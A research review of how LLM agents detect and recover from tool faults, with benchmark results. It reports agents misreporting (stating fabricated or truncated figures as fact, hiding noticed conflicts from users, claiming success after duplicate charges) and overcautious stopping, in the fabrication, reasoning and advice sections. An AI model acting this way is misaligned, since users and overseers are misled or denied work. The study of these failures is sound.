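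Whether a benchmark favours persistence or caution depends on its mix of tasks. An agent loses nothing by never giving up if every task has a solution, and it gets a perfect score by always declining if none does. *Bench2Robust* (2026) therefore separates three situations: the original route still works, it is blocked but another exists, or the task has become unsolvable. It uses all three to train agents but scores only the first two, because the benchmarks it builds on give no credit for stopping on an unsolvable task.

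### Recovering from the agent's own mistakes

After an internal error, the tools may all work, but the agent's files and its record of earlier steps may be wrong. *Recovery-Bench* tests whether agents can recover from this state by starting them partway through failed runs. Each agent gets the altered files and the record of earlier steps, and has to complete the task from there.

Models ranked differently when they took over failed runs than when they started fresh. GPT-5 did relatively poorly on fresh starts but much better on takeovers. This is more direct evidence than ToolMaze's that clean scores can put agents in the wrong order. However, the two rankings may cover different mixes of tasks, since only tasks that some agent failed can supply a failed run. Taking over a failed run may also differ from recognising a mistake in one's own reasoning.

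A poor result in such a test could come from the damaged files or from the misleading history, and these need different remedies. *ContinuityBench* offers a way to separate the two causes by interrupting a run and resuming it from the same state with different amounts of information about what happened before, including none. *ReTerm* (2026) compares two versions of a model, only one of them trained for recovery, in five case studies that resume both versions from the same failed state with the same history.

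Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, makes the stronger claim that the ability to recover predicts success better than getting things right at first. The study uses KAMI, a benchmark of office tasks involving files, spreadsheets and databases. Roig reviewed 900 runs by hand, 30 for each combination of three models and ten tasks. The models were Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, all run without written reasoning.

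One task shows why the claim is plausible. The agent has to create two files in a folder, but the instructions don't mention that the folder doesn't exist. A careful agent checks first and creates the folder. Another tries to write the files, gets an error message, creates the folder and tries again. Both succeed, and the second loses only a few of its 20 rounds. Roig also found that model size was a poor guide to reliability. Llama 4 Maverick is more than ten times as large as Granite 4 Small but did only slightly better on some tasks. Roig attributes DeepSeek V3.1's advantage mainly to further training by reinforcement learning, since the lower-scoring DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture.

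Three models are too few to establish a general rule about what predicts success. Even an irrelevant measure has a one-in-six chance of ranking three models in the right order. The 900 runs show how these models behave in many cases, but they don't add more models to the comparison. The claim that recovery predicts success is also partly circular, because if recovery means getting back to a correct result, a run with recovery is almost by definition successful.

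Whether initial correctness or recovery better predicts success also depends on how much the models differ in each. In the earlier formula, the share of steps that stay wrong is (1 − p)(1 − dr), where p is step accuracy and dr is the chance of noticing and repairing an error. If p ranges from 0.97 to 0.99 across a group of models and dr from 0.3 to 0.9, the difference in p changes the share of wrong steps by a factor of three and the difference in dr changes it by a factor of seven, so recovery is the better predictor. If p ranges from 0.90 to 0.99 and dr from 0.5 to 0.8, the factors are ten and 2.5, so initial correctness is the better predictor.

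Results from robot control also suggest that how well agents recover from failure depends on the task. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) counted failed actions when frontier agents controlled robots directly. On the RoboDojo benchmark, 62 per cent of successful runs included at least one failed action, so recovery was common. But agents succeeded in 63 per cent of runs with no failed actions, 34 per cent of those with one or two, and 9 per cent of those with three or more. On another benchmark, Astranomy, one or two failed actions did not lower the success rate, which was 75 per cent with them and 71 per cent without.

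KAMI's full data could support a better test of Roig's claim. The data cover almost 60 model configurations, with about 240 runs of each task per model. An evaluator could measure initial correctness and recovery on half of the tasks, then check which better predicts success on the other half.

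## Noticing that something has gone wrong

A fault is obvious when it produces an error message. To notice a silent fault, which produces none, the agent has to compare the result with what it would expect from the task, the source or its own knowledge.

Detection means noticing a problem, replanning means changing course because of it, and recovery means still reaching a correct result. Each can occur without the others. In the job-training example, an agent that only detects the problem might remark that the last enrolment year in the file looks too early, but still report an effect of 2 per cent. An agent that only replans might find 2 per cent surprisingly low, blame its regression and switch to a different one, still with half the data. The fault made it change course, but it never noticed the fault. An agent might also recover without detecting or replanning if its original plan includes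 a second download, one enrolment year at a time to save memory. Each request stays under the row limit, so the final estimate uses every record, though the agent never learns that the first file was incomplete.

### A broken calculator

The finding that language models accept wrong output from tools that fail silently goes back to *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024). The study gave five models 300 short sums, such as 9 × (20 + 7), together with a calculator's output. The broken version of the calculator changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign, and gave no error message. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47 per cent lower than with no calculator.

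A short warning that the calculator can be wrong helped most of the models. When they wrote out their reasoning, the warning raised Command-R+ from 60 to 84 per cent correct and GPT-4, which relied on the calculator less to begin with, from 86 to 89. The models did better still when they only had to accept or reject an output. GPT-4 judged at least 91 per cent of outputs correctly with every prompt. The larger models rejected most wrong outputs even on sums they could not solve themselves, so an agent can detect a fault without being able to work out the right answer.

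Silent faults are fairly common outside the laboratory. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) collected incident reports from 1,774 open-source projects that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared interface. Of the 13,824 failures, 71.2 per cent were explicit errors, 9.7 per cent were delays or missing replies, and 19.1 per cent were wrong or malformed content with no error. The real share of silent faults is probably higher, because people report only the failures they notice.

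In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi sent queries containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases. Eleven answered at least one of these queries as if nothing were wrong. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered query, which was up to 691 times too large.

### With and without an error message

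In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan measured detection, replanning and recovery separately in the same runs, using 24 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. In each faulted trial, one call went wrong in one of four ways: it timed out, the tool had disappeared, a parameter had been renamed, or the tool returned a plausible but wrong value. The wrong value might be a number shifted by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with an item missing.

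The six models form three pairs, each with a reasoning and a non-reasoning model from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Every model attempted each task twice under each fault and twice without one, which makes 240 trials per model. The Claude pair then repeated all 240 trials with an extra line in the prompt, bringing the total to 1,920. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, usually because the agent did not call the affected tool.

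A model judge read the call, its result and the agent's next message, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge's input had no label for whether the trial contained a fault. A trial counted as a recovery only if the final state of the environment matched the state that the same model reached in a clean run.

| Condition | Treated the result as a problem | Matched a clean run's final state |
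|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Time-out | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents treated visible errors as problems in 91.3 per cent of trials overall and silent corruption in 58.8 per cent. The three visible faults all produced an error message, and agents noticed them almost equally often even though they call for different responses.

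Agents also complained about 26.8 per cent of results that were fine, so some of the apparent detections of corruption may be luck. If agents raise false alarms at a rate g whatever the result contains, and report problems at a rate d when there is a fault, then the share of faults they really notice is:

(d − g) / (1 − g)

This is 44 per cent (0.320 / 0.732) for silent corruption and 88 per cent for visible errors. The assumption is crude, but the correction widens the gap.

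Recovery rates varied little with detection rates. Two clean runs of the same model and task reached the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time, so recovery rates near 60 per cent are within ordinary variation, and only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery. Silent corruption can still cause harm that this measure misses, because a wrong value that the agent only passes on to the user leaves the environment unchanged. The truncated job-training download, for example, would damage the report without damaging any database.

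The agent recovered in 55.6 per cent of trials in which it noticed the fault and 55.7 per cent of those in which it did not. Among trials with the same fault, noticing was associated with higher odds of recovery (an odds ratio of 1.51). When Kraishan also adjusted for differences between models, the odds ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant.

The extra prompt line asked the Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. They detected silent corruption 60.6 per cent of the time without the line and 59.6 per cent with it. The warning about the broken calculator worked better, perhaps because the models given that warning had only one output to examine, while these agents also had to carry out a plan.

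All the detection figures depend on the judge, whose labels Kraishan compared with hand-coded ones using Cohen's kappa. If two coders agree on a share a of cases and would agree on a share e by chance, then:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Kraishan first tried to separate agents that acknowledged a problem from those that explained it away, but the judge and the human agreed too rarely when using three categories (kappa = 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). On the simpler question of whether the agent treated the result as a problem, they agreed in 85.9 per cent of 92 trials (kappa = 0.69). That agreement is high enough to support a gap of 32 points, but it gives weaker support for small differences between models.

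### Fabrication and honest failure

An agent may report a right or wrong answer whether or not it notices a fault. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) therefore sorts agents' final answers into three groups: correct, fabricated (a specific wrong or unsupported result stated as fact) and honest failure. This slightly overstates honest failure, because that group includes runs that produced no answer.

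The test has 30 tasks with real files, databases, a restricted command line and a local web server. It injects nine kinds of fault, and each task has another route to the answer. The results cover 2,100 faulted runs by four models. DeepSeek-V4 did best, answering correctly in 68 per cent of its runs and fabricating in 6 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B did worst, answering correctly in 19 per cent and fabricating in 26 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4, at 63 per cent, but fabricated more than three times as often, at 19 per cent.

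The type of fault strongly affected how agents failed:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated or otherwise partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Time-out | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| File or resource not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
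| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one truncated run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows" when the correct figure was $48,750. It had correctly added up the half of the rows it received, but that evidence did not support a claim about all of them. "Fabrication" may sound harsh for this error, since the agent invented nothing. The agent in the job-training example makes the same mistake.

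The 38.3 per cent figure probably understates the danger of partial data, because in 101 of those 324 runs the agent either never made the targeted call or got a result that the fault could not degrade. Kaynar and colleagues also conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. In their analysis, the type of fault explains about 6 per cent of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4 per cent. That ranking holds for these four models, but the two factors leave most of the variation unexplained.

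Two model judges applied this way of scoring more consistently than labels for behaviour. They agreed on only 67 per cent of 216 runs (κ = 0.58) when sorting them into categories such as retry loop, drift and fabrication. Agreement rose to 94 per cent (κ = 0.91) when they compared the final answers with the correct ones and chose among the three outcomes.

### Accepting bad data on first contact

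Kaynar and colleagues found that agents that retried less fabricated more, though one might expect fabrication to follow many failed attempts. With faults that no retry could clear, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7 per cent of runs. Those that retried at least three times fabricated in 7.0 per cent and failed honestly in 82.2 per cent. The researchers explain this as "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts bad data the first time it sees them and builds its answer on them.

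Part of that contrast comes from the counting method, because a truncated result never fails visibly and those runs therefore fall into the low-retry group automatically. The researchers therefore counted how often agents repeated the faulted call itself when it returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 such runs, the agents repeated it at most once, and 27.8 per cent of the 554 ended in fabrication. This is still only indirect evidence that the agents noticed nothing, because an agent can notice a gap and fill it from another file without repeating the call.

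In a further, more convincing experiment, Kaynar and colleagues varied only what the tool returned, keeping the tool, the point of failure and the persistence of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2 per cent of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8 per cent when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0 per cent when it refused access. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25 per cent of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, fabricated about as often with a refusal (33 per cent) as with partial data (37 per cent).

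### Checking answers against tool outputs

Many fabricated answers contain a number that appears in no tool output, and ordinary code can check for that. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that uses this check. Before the agent submits its answer, code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and recomputes sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checks whether the answer addresses the original question. If a check fails, the agent is told to correct the problem and may revise once. After an error has appeared, Sonnet also reviews the run at the end of each step.

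With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. Some of the gain may come from a stronger model's advice rather than from the checks. An earlier version that only asked a model whether the answer looked fabricated worked badly. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones.

The monitor helped much less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. With the final model check switched off, the fabrication rate was 40.7 per cent. The false total of $32,000 would pass every check in code, because it is the sum of the rows the agent received. The step-by-step review did not help either, because it starts only after an error, and the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. Telling agents not to fabricate reduced fabrication to 13.7 per cent overall, but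 did not reduce it on partial data.

To catch a truncated file, a check needs information from outside the file, such as the archive's row count.

### Does written reasoning help?

The two studies seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps. In all three of Kraishan's pairs, the reasoning model treated fewer faults as problems than the other model in the pair did. But when Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent, and from 38 to 52 per cent on partial data.

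| | Kraishan | Kaynar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Reasoning model or sibling from the same family | Same models, with or without written reasoning |
| What the study measured | Whether the next message treats the result as a problem | Whether the final answer is correct, fabricated or an honest failure |
| Result with reasoning | Detection 9.3 points lower | Fabrication 8.3 points lower |
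| Success with reasoning | No clear difference | No difference (45.6% and 45.5%) |

The studies compare different amounts of reasoning. The sibling models without a thinking phase in Kraishan's study could still write a few sentences between calls, so it tests whether extra deliberation helps beyond ordinary text. Kaynar and colleagues removed the ordinary text. Some reasoning could easily be better than none even if adding more doesn't help further.

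They also measured different things. Kraishan's judge read what the agent said next, so an agent that noticed a problem but did not mention it counted as having missed it. A reasoning model can note its doubts in its reasoning, so it may express fewer of them in its messages.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), Yang, Song and colleagues report results that support this explanation. They altered web search results, code output and sub-agents' summaries, and measured how often the false content appeared in the final answer. Qwen3-235B repeated plausible false search results in 75.7 per cent of runs, and its reasoning version did so in 57.7 per cent. For altered code output, the rates were 37.9 and 19.2 per cent. The smaller Qwen3 pair showed the same pattern, although in Kraishan's study the Qwen reasoning model noticed least.

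Even so, the reasoning models often noticed the conflict without telling the user. In runs where the two Qwen reasoning models gave a wrong number from altered code output, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict 88 and 96 per cent of the time, and had often included the right number. Across all 14 models, only 4.2 per cent of answers that repeated false search or code results warned the user. A judge who saw only the messages would have recorded very little detection.

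The drop in detection that Kraishan found also varied by model. It was 16.6 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, and only Qwen's drop was robust to a change in the statistical model. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

Kraishan found that the reasoning models scored 10.4 points higher on replanning, but the measure counts any next call that differs from the failed one as replanning. An agent that accepts a corrupted value and moves on to the next step of its original plan therefore counts as replanning, and an agent that sensibly repeats a timed-out call does not. This makes the difference weak evidence that reasoning models adapt better.

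Reasoning probably keeps some bad data out of final answers without making agents more likely to report what they have noticed. Neither study found that reasoning made agents succeed more often. When Kaynar and colleagues removed it, the extra fabrications replaced honest failures, which fell from 37 to 29 per cent. A cleaner test would run one model with and without reasoning against the same silent fault, and score its reasoning, messages and final answer separately.

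### Noticing without acting

If agents often see a problem and report the bad value anyway, better detection alone will not help much. Dip and colleagues tested this by giving agents proof that a result was wrong. For example, suppose a catalogue holds 150 liver samples, 60 of them from women, and the service ignores the filter for sex. A request for liver samples from women returns 150, and so does a request for liver samples not from women. The two counts should add up to 150, but they add up to 300. The scaffold can run this check with two extra queries, and the check does not require the right answer.

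Seven open-weight models reported a wrong count in 74.0 per cent of runs with silent faults. When the scaffold warned them that the count had failed the check, the rate was still 70.1 per cent. The agents did respond to the warning, since their stated confidence averaged 0.43, compared with 1.00 in clean runs. Allowing them to answer that the count "cannot be determined" cut the rate to 18.2 per cent. When the scaffold withheld the suspect number, only 1.7 per cent of answers were wrong, but correct answers also fell, from 16.4 to 2.4 per cent, because the agents mostly reported failure instead of recovering the right count.

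*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) also found that models need an acceptable alternative to answering. In its test, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call a tool that never returned a usable value. Under the standard prompt, the model never answered dishonestly when the result carried an error status, but it did so 45.3 per cent of the time when the status was "ok" and the value was a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]". The rate of dishonest answers across all faults fell from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent when the model first had to write a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or had failed. However, because every result was unusable, a model that always wrote "failed" would have got a perfect score. The test therefore can't show whether the extra line also makes models reject good data.

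To recover, an agent also needs to know of another way to do the failed step. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) attached warnings to suspicious results in ToolMaze. When the warnings came with a list of tools that could redo the step, completion rose from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent across four models. In separate controls, a warning without the list did not raise completion, and more detail about what was wrong made no detectable difference.

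### Newer models

The most capable agents in the studies by Kraishan and by Kaynar and colleagues were Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4, neither of which was among the strongest models of late 2026.

Recent models cope well with faults that mostly come with an error message. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) had agents file an issue and write a report in GitLab, a platform for software projects, while calls failed. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case with a known outcome. The task was also easy because the prompt supplied the text of the issue and the report, and the scaffold handled some of the recovery automatically.

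Newer models still miss silent faults. Dip and colleagues ran their counting tasks on three versions of GPT-5.6. Sol was the most accurate in clean runs, at 98.6 per cent, but gave a wrong count in 89.4 per cent of runs with a silent fault. Terra and Luna did so in 62.3 and 59.0 per cent. These faults are hard to notice because the service returns only a number and repeats the error on every call. With a warning, Sol's rate fell to 11.3 per cent, but Terra's was still 53.9 per cent and Luna's was 63.2. When told to run the consistency check themselves, the three models almost stopped giving wrong counts, but their accuracy in clean runs fell from 92.1 to 20.4 per cent, apparently because they treated correct results as suspect and gave no answer.

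Yang and colleagues gave altered search results to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four repeated plausible false answers about half the time, and in 33 to 40 per cent of cases on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Some of this trust is reasonable, because a search result may be more recent than what a model learned in training, but that reason does not apply to mathematics. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), false tool results on mathematical problems lowered a Claude Sonnet model's score from 100 to 81.5 per cent and a Claude Haiku model's from 100 to 72.4 per cent, though each model had fewer than 30 graded trials with false results.

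None of these tests of silent faults includes GPT-6.2 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026. These models may well do better, but Sol's results are a reason not to infer that from high scores in clean runs.

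## How to score recovery

Suppose two agents each complete 45 per cent of their tasks when a tool fails. In clean runs, the first completes 90 per cent of the same tasks and the second only 50 per cent. The fault halves the first agent's success rate and lowers the second's by only a tenth, but a ranking by success under faults would show them as equal. Most of the second agent's failures are not caused by the fault, because it fails half of the tasks even in clean runs.

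### The conditional recovery rate

To separate the two causes, a tester can pair each faulted run with a clean run of the same task and count only the pairs whose clean run succeeded:

conditional recovery rate = pairs in which both runs succeed / pairs in which the clean run succeeds

If each agent succeeds under a fault only on tasks it also completes in a clean run, the first agent's rate is 45/90, or 50 per cent, and the second's is 45/50, or 90 per cent.

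*UndoBench* reports both kinds of figure. In its main study, 2,406 of 2,880 clean runs succeeded (83.5 per cent). The agent succeeded in both the clean and the faulted run in 1,124 pairs, which is 39.0 per cent of all pairs and 46.7 per cent of those with a successful clean run. Of the 1,756 faulted runs that failed, 474 had a clean run that also failed, so inability to do the task accounts for a minority of the failures.

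The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, so its absolute figures are a poor guide to current agents. A later part used Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which succeeded in 79.2 per cent of clean runs and had a conditional rate of 21.5 per cent when the scaffold simply repeated failed calls. Both parts used the same 12 workflows, so the margins of error are wide. For Gemini, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 to 44 per cent.

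The conditional rate also scores each agent on its own set of tasks. A weak agent that solves only easy tasks is tested for recovery only on those tasks, where recovery may also be easy. *UndoBench* therefore compared its two small models on the ten workflows that both could complete. The smaller model recovered in 54.2 per cent of pairs and the larger in 44.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On one storage workflow, all 240 clean runs failed, so the conditional rate is undefined.

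### When the fault does nothing

An agent's conditional rate can be well below 100 per cent even if the fault has no effect. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 per cent of runs on every task, independently each time, with or without the fault. Among pairs in which the clean run succeeds, the faulted run also succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so the conditional rate is 80 per cent. A reader might wrongly attribute the other 20 per cent to the fault, although the agent fails that often without it.

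In general, if the agent's chance of success on task t is pₜ, a harmless fault gives a conditional rate of:

Σ pₜ² / Σ pₜ

The rate partly measures consistency, so two agents that both solve 80 per cent of tasks on average can get different rates. An agent that always solves eight tasks in ten and never solves the other two gets a rate of 100 per cent. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and solves the rest 60 per cent of the time gets a rate of 85 per cent.

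The remedy is to compare clean runs with other clean runs, as *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* did. The tester runs each task clean at least twice and measures how often the second run succeeds when the first did. If that rate is 80 per cent, and it falls to 60 per cent when the second run has a fault, the fault has eliminated a quarter of the agent's successes, not 40 per cent.

The importance of the correction depends on the set-up. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* repeated clean runs of 20 tasks five times at a sampling temperature of zero, and the typical pair of runs had the same structure. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reran a fixed set of function calls, and scores typically changed by about 1 percentage point or less.

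The main study in *UndoBench* also seems to have had little random variation. For each of the three recovery methods, exactly 802 of 960 clean runs succeeded. None of the 474 pairs with a failed clean run succeeded under the fault, though independent runs would have produced some successes. The problem did appear on a small scale with the newer models. In one experiment, 21 of 762 pairs counted as failures to recover, but the fault could not have caused 17 of them, because the model had returned an empty or invalid response before it called any tool.

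Another approach is to reduce the variation. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records all the tool responses in a clean run, then replays them to the agent with one altered. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, the real tool answers it. When Mazumder and Lia reran 36 of their 120 scenarios, every pass or fail result was the same.

### Paying twice

The fault in *UndoBench*'s main study is a lost acknowledgment. Suppose an agent charges a customer for a subscription renewal. The payment service takes the money, but the connection drops before its reply arrives, so the agent sees a time-out. If the agent repeats the call, the customer pays twice.

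The agent correctly states in its final answer that the subscription has been renewed, and the subscription is active, so a grader that checks only those two things would miss the mistake. To find it, the grader has to count the charges.

Research agents face the same hazard whenever they write data. In the job-training example, suppose the agent finds the missing 20,000 records and adds them to its table. The database's reply is lost, so the agent adds them again, and the later participants now count twice. If the effect is 2 per cent for the early half and 14 per cent for the later half, the estimate becomes about 10 per cent instead of 8.

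*UndoBench* found duplicates in 53.3 per cent of 960 trials when the scaffold repeated any failed call up to three times. That figure depends heavily on the mix of services. Five of the 12 workflows had no protection against repeats, and all 400 of their trials produced duplicates. A database migration produced none, because the database blocked repeats of the same change.

The standard protection against duplicate requests is an idempotency key, a label the client attaches to a request. The service carries out only one request per label and answers any repeat with the original result. In the subscription workflow, keys raised the conditional recovery rate from 40 to 100 per cent. When every service in the benchmark accepted keys, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 together reached 97.2 per cent.

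Stronger models often avoid duplicates by checking whether a write succeeded before retrying it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, databases and similar work, and graded them from a ledger of everything the services did. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if it was refunded. Six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated 0.5 per cent of writes whose acknowledgment was lost, while two weaker models duplicated 18 per cent.

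The same frontier models duplicated 56 per cent of writes when the original request was merely slow. Li proves that checking cannot solve this case in general. When a payment request times out, it may have failed, or it may still take effect ten minutes later. An agent that looks for the payment after one minute finds nothing in either case. It must send the request again to finish the task in the first case, but because it can't tell the two apart, it also sends the request again in the second, and the payment goes through twice.

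Waiting works if the longest possible delay is known. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking got 99 per cent of tasks exactly right. When delays ran up to two hours, even waiting an hour got only 84 per cent right, while using keys that the scaffold attached automatically got 94 per cent right.

Agents reported success in 90 per cent of the runs in which they had duplicated something, so their reports are nearly useless for scoring this fault.

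### Is the score for the model or the scaffold?

Gemini 3.8 Flash produced duplicates in 65.6 per cent of *UndoBench*'s trials with simple retries, but in 14 per cent of Li's trials with comparable faults. The tasks differ, and Li instructs the model to perform every action exactly once. Also, *UndoBench*'s scaffold repeats the call automatically, whereas in Li's basic set-up the model sees the time-out and chooses what to do. When Li added automatic retries to the scaffold, the share of tasks done exactly once fell from 72 to 50 per cent.

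A scaffold can also raise the score. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compared recovery rules on the same 100 tasks with the same faults. A scaffold that chose its response by the type of failure succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 94.5 per cent for one that only retried and 93.8 per cent for one that always replanned from the start. When only one recovery attempt was allowed, the rates were 94.0, 85.3 and 88.2 per cent respectively. These experiments mostly tested the control program without a live model, so the differences come from the scaffold alone.

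The position of an error message affects how a model responds to it. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models on failures that required a retry, a corrected call or a stop. Llama 3.3 70B stopped correctly after 95 per cent of unrecoverable errors when the message stayed in the tool's reply. It stopped after only 2 per cent when the scaffold deleted the failed call and added a note about it, with advice to stop, to the user's earlier message. It stopped after 100 per cent when the scaffold kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message.

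Woo and colleagues then built the last format into the program that serves the model. On ToolMaze, it raised success on visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 for those with 32 to 70 billion. On the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, it made no measurable difference. The gains were modest partly because the program had to guess the type of error from its wording. It gave the right advice for only 29.8 per cent of ToolMaze's visible errors, and usually gave none.

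Advice can also do harm. In AgentFaultBench, the GitLab test described earlier, Gupta compared specific recovery advice with a neutral reminder to take one more turn. Across 1,944 planned runs, advice changed the success rate by −8.33 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 0.00 for GPT-4.1 mini and +1.06 for GPT-4.1. The last two results are inconclusive because some data are missing. GPT-4o mini succeeded with the reminder but failed with advice in 20 cases, all involving rate limits that would have cleared within five seconds. The advice ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete," and in these cases the agent reported the task incomplete without calling any of its tools, which were still available.

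The neutral reminder is an important control for judging whether advice helps. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o mini, the plain scaffold succeeded in 44 of 144 runs, the scaffold with advice in 89, and the one with the neutral reminder in 93, so advice did no better than a neutral reminder. Some of the neutral reminder's extra successes came in runs that never triggered a reminder, so the extra turn a reminder adds does not explain the whole gain.

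Revised advice that added information from the scaffold's own records did help GPT-4o mini. On new versions of the task, the model completed the work in 161 of 192 runs with this advice, compared with 142 with the reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 could not benefit because they already completed the recoverable cases.

A recovery score applies to a model and scaffold together. A tester comparing models has to keep the retry rule, error format and any advice the same, while one comparing scaffolds has to use the same model and allow the same number of extra attempts. Iannillo and colleagues tested two sizes of one open model in three scaffolds. With faults added, the larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but the scaffolds differed somewhat in how well they handled faults.

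### Placing the fault

A test of recovery needs evidence that recovery is possible. *Permission Denied* (2026), which runs coding agents under strict security rules, first replays each task's reference solution under the strictest rules. If that solution no longer works, the researchers try to write one that complies. They classify a task as blocked by design if the rules forbid an action the task requires.

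If a fault is silent, the agent also needs a way to discover it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) accepts a case only if a permitted series of calls has been shown to expose the false information before the agent has to use it. It also injects faults only into tasks that the same agent has already solved without them.

One of the faults He and colleagues tested affects an airline tool that reports a successful change without saving it. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those, they never saw the unchanged reservation, in 27 they saw it only after acting on the report, and in the other 17 they had seen it beforehand. Describing all 101 runs as ignoring the evidence would be wrong, since in most of them the agent had not checked the reservation before acting. Whether agents checked also depended on the interface. In a separate comparison, removing a cue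 to reread the reservation raised reliance on the false report from 76 of 115 runs to all 115.

The timing of a fault can affect recovery more than any other factor. *UndoBench* tested four workflows with faults before, during and after a change to an outside system. With simple retries, the newer models recovered in 77 per cent of pairs when the fault came before the change, 43 per cent when it came after, and none when it came during the change. Checking before each retry raised the rate to 75 per cent for faults after the change, but only to 26 per cent for faults during it. In one workflow, an interrupted operation left a lock file that blocked every later attempt, and the agent had no suitable way to remove it.

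The timing of faults can also distort comparisons between them. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, time-outs and corrupted values typically occurred at the second call, while missing tools and renamed parameters typically occurred at the fifth. Some of the apparent difference between these faults may therefore come from their timing.

Some faults never occur because the agent does not call the affected tool. In the same study, missing tools took effect in only 71 per cent of trials and renamed parameters in 74 per cent, and Kraishan excluded the other trials. Iannillo and colleagues kept such runs in their main result, which was that faults reduced the average task-completion score by 60 per cent, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Without the 12.2 per cent of runs that had received no fault, the drop was 67 per cent.

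Keeping runs in which the agent never called the faulty tool makes agents look more robust, but removing them limits the sample to runs in which the agent chose to call it. In Iannillo and colleagues' study, the agent gave a plausible answer without using any tools in 17 of the 55 fault-free runs. A tester can report scores both with and without the runs that lack the tool call, and compare the faulted runs with clean runs in which the agent made the same call.

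### Realistic faults

A realistic mixture of faults is hard to specify. Iannillo and colleagues based theirs on the incident reports they had collected, which made 91.3 per cent of the faults permanent and fewer than 1 per cent transient. The true share of transient faults is surely higher, because few people report an error that disappears when they try again. The researchers therefore call their mixture a stress test. They also ran the injection program with all faults switched off and found no detectable effect on the agents, which rules out the program as the cause of the drop.

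An injected fault should not leave traces that real faults lack. *CatchBench* (2026), which tests whether monitoring methods can locate faults in agent runs, checked its own data for such traces. A simple rule based only on how the researchers had constructed the faults found all 188 and raised no false alarms in the 188 matching clean runs, so a monitor could get a perfect score on this data by recognising the injection method.

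### Limits on steps

Recovery takes extra steps, so a step limit that is generous in clean runs may be tight after a fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* stopped each trial after 15 tool calls, while the reference solutions typically needed seven. That leaves enough room for a retry but perhaps not for a long detour.

The number of extra calls an agent makes after a fault also varies by scaffold. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026; a different Gupta from AgentFaultBench's) found that a plain ReAct agent made 1.2 extra calls per fault, while one that also wrote reflections on its failures made 1.8. The plain agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflecting agent from 35 of 52.

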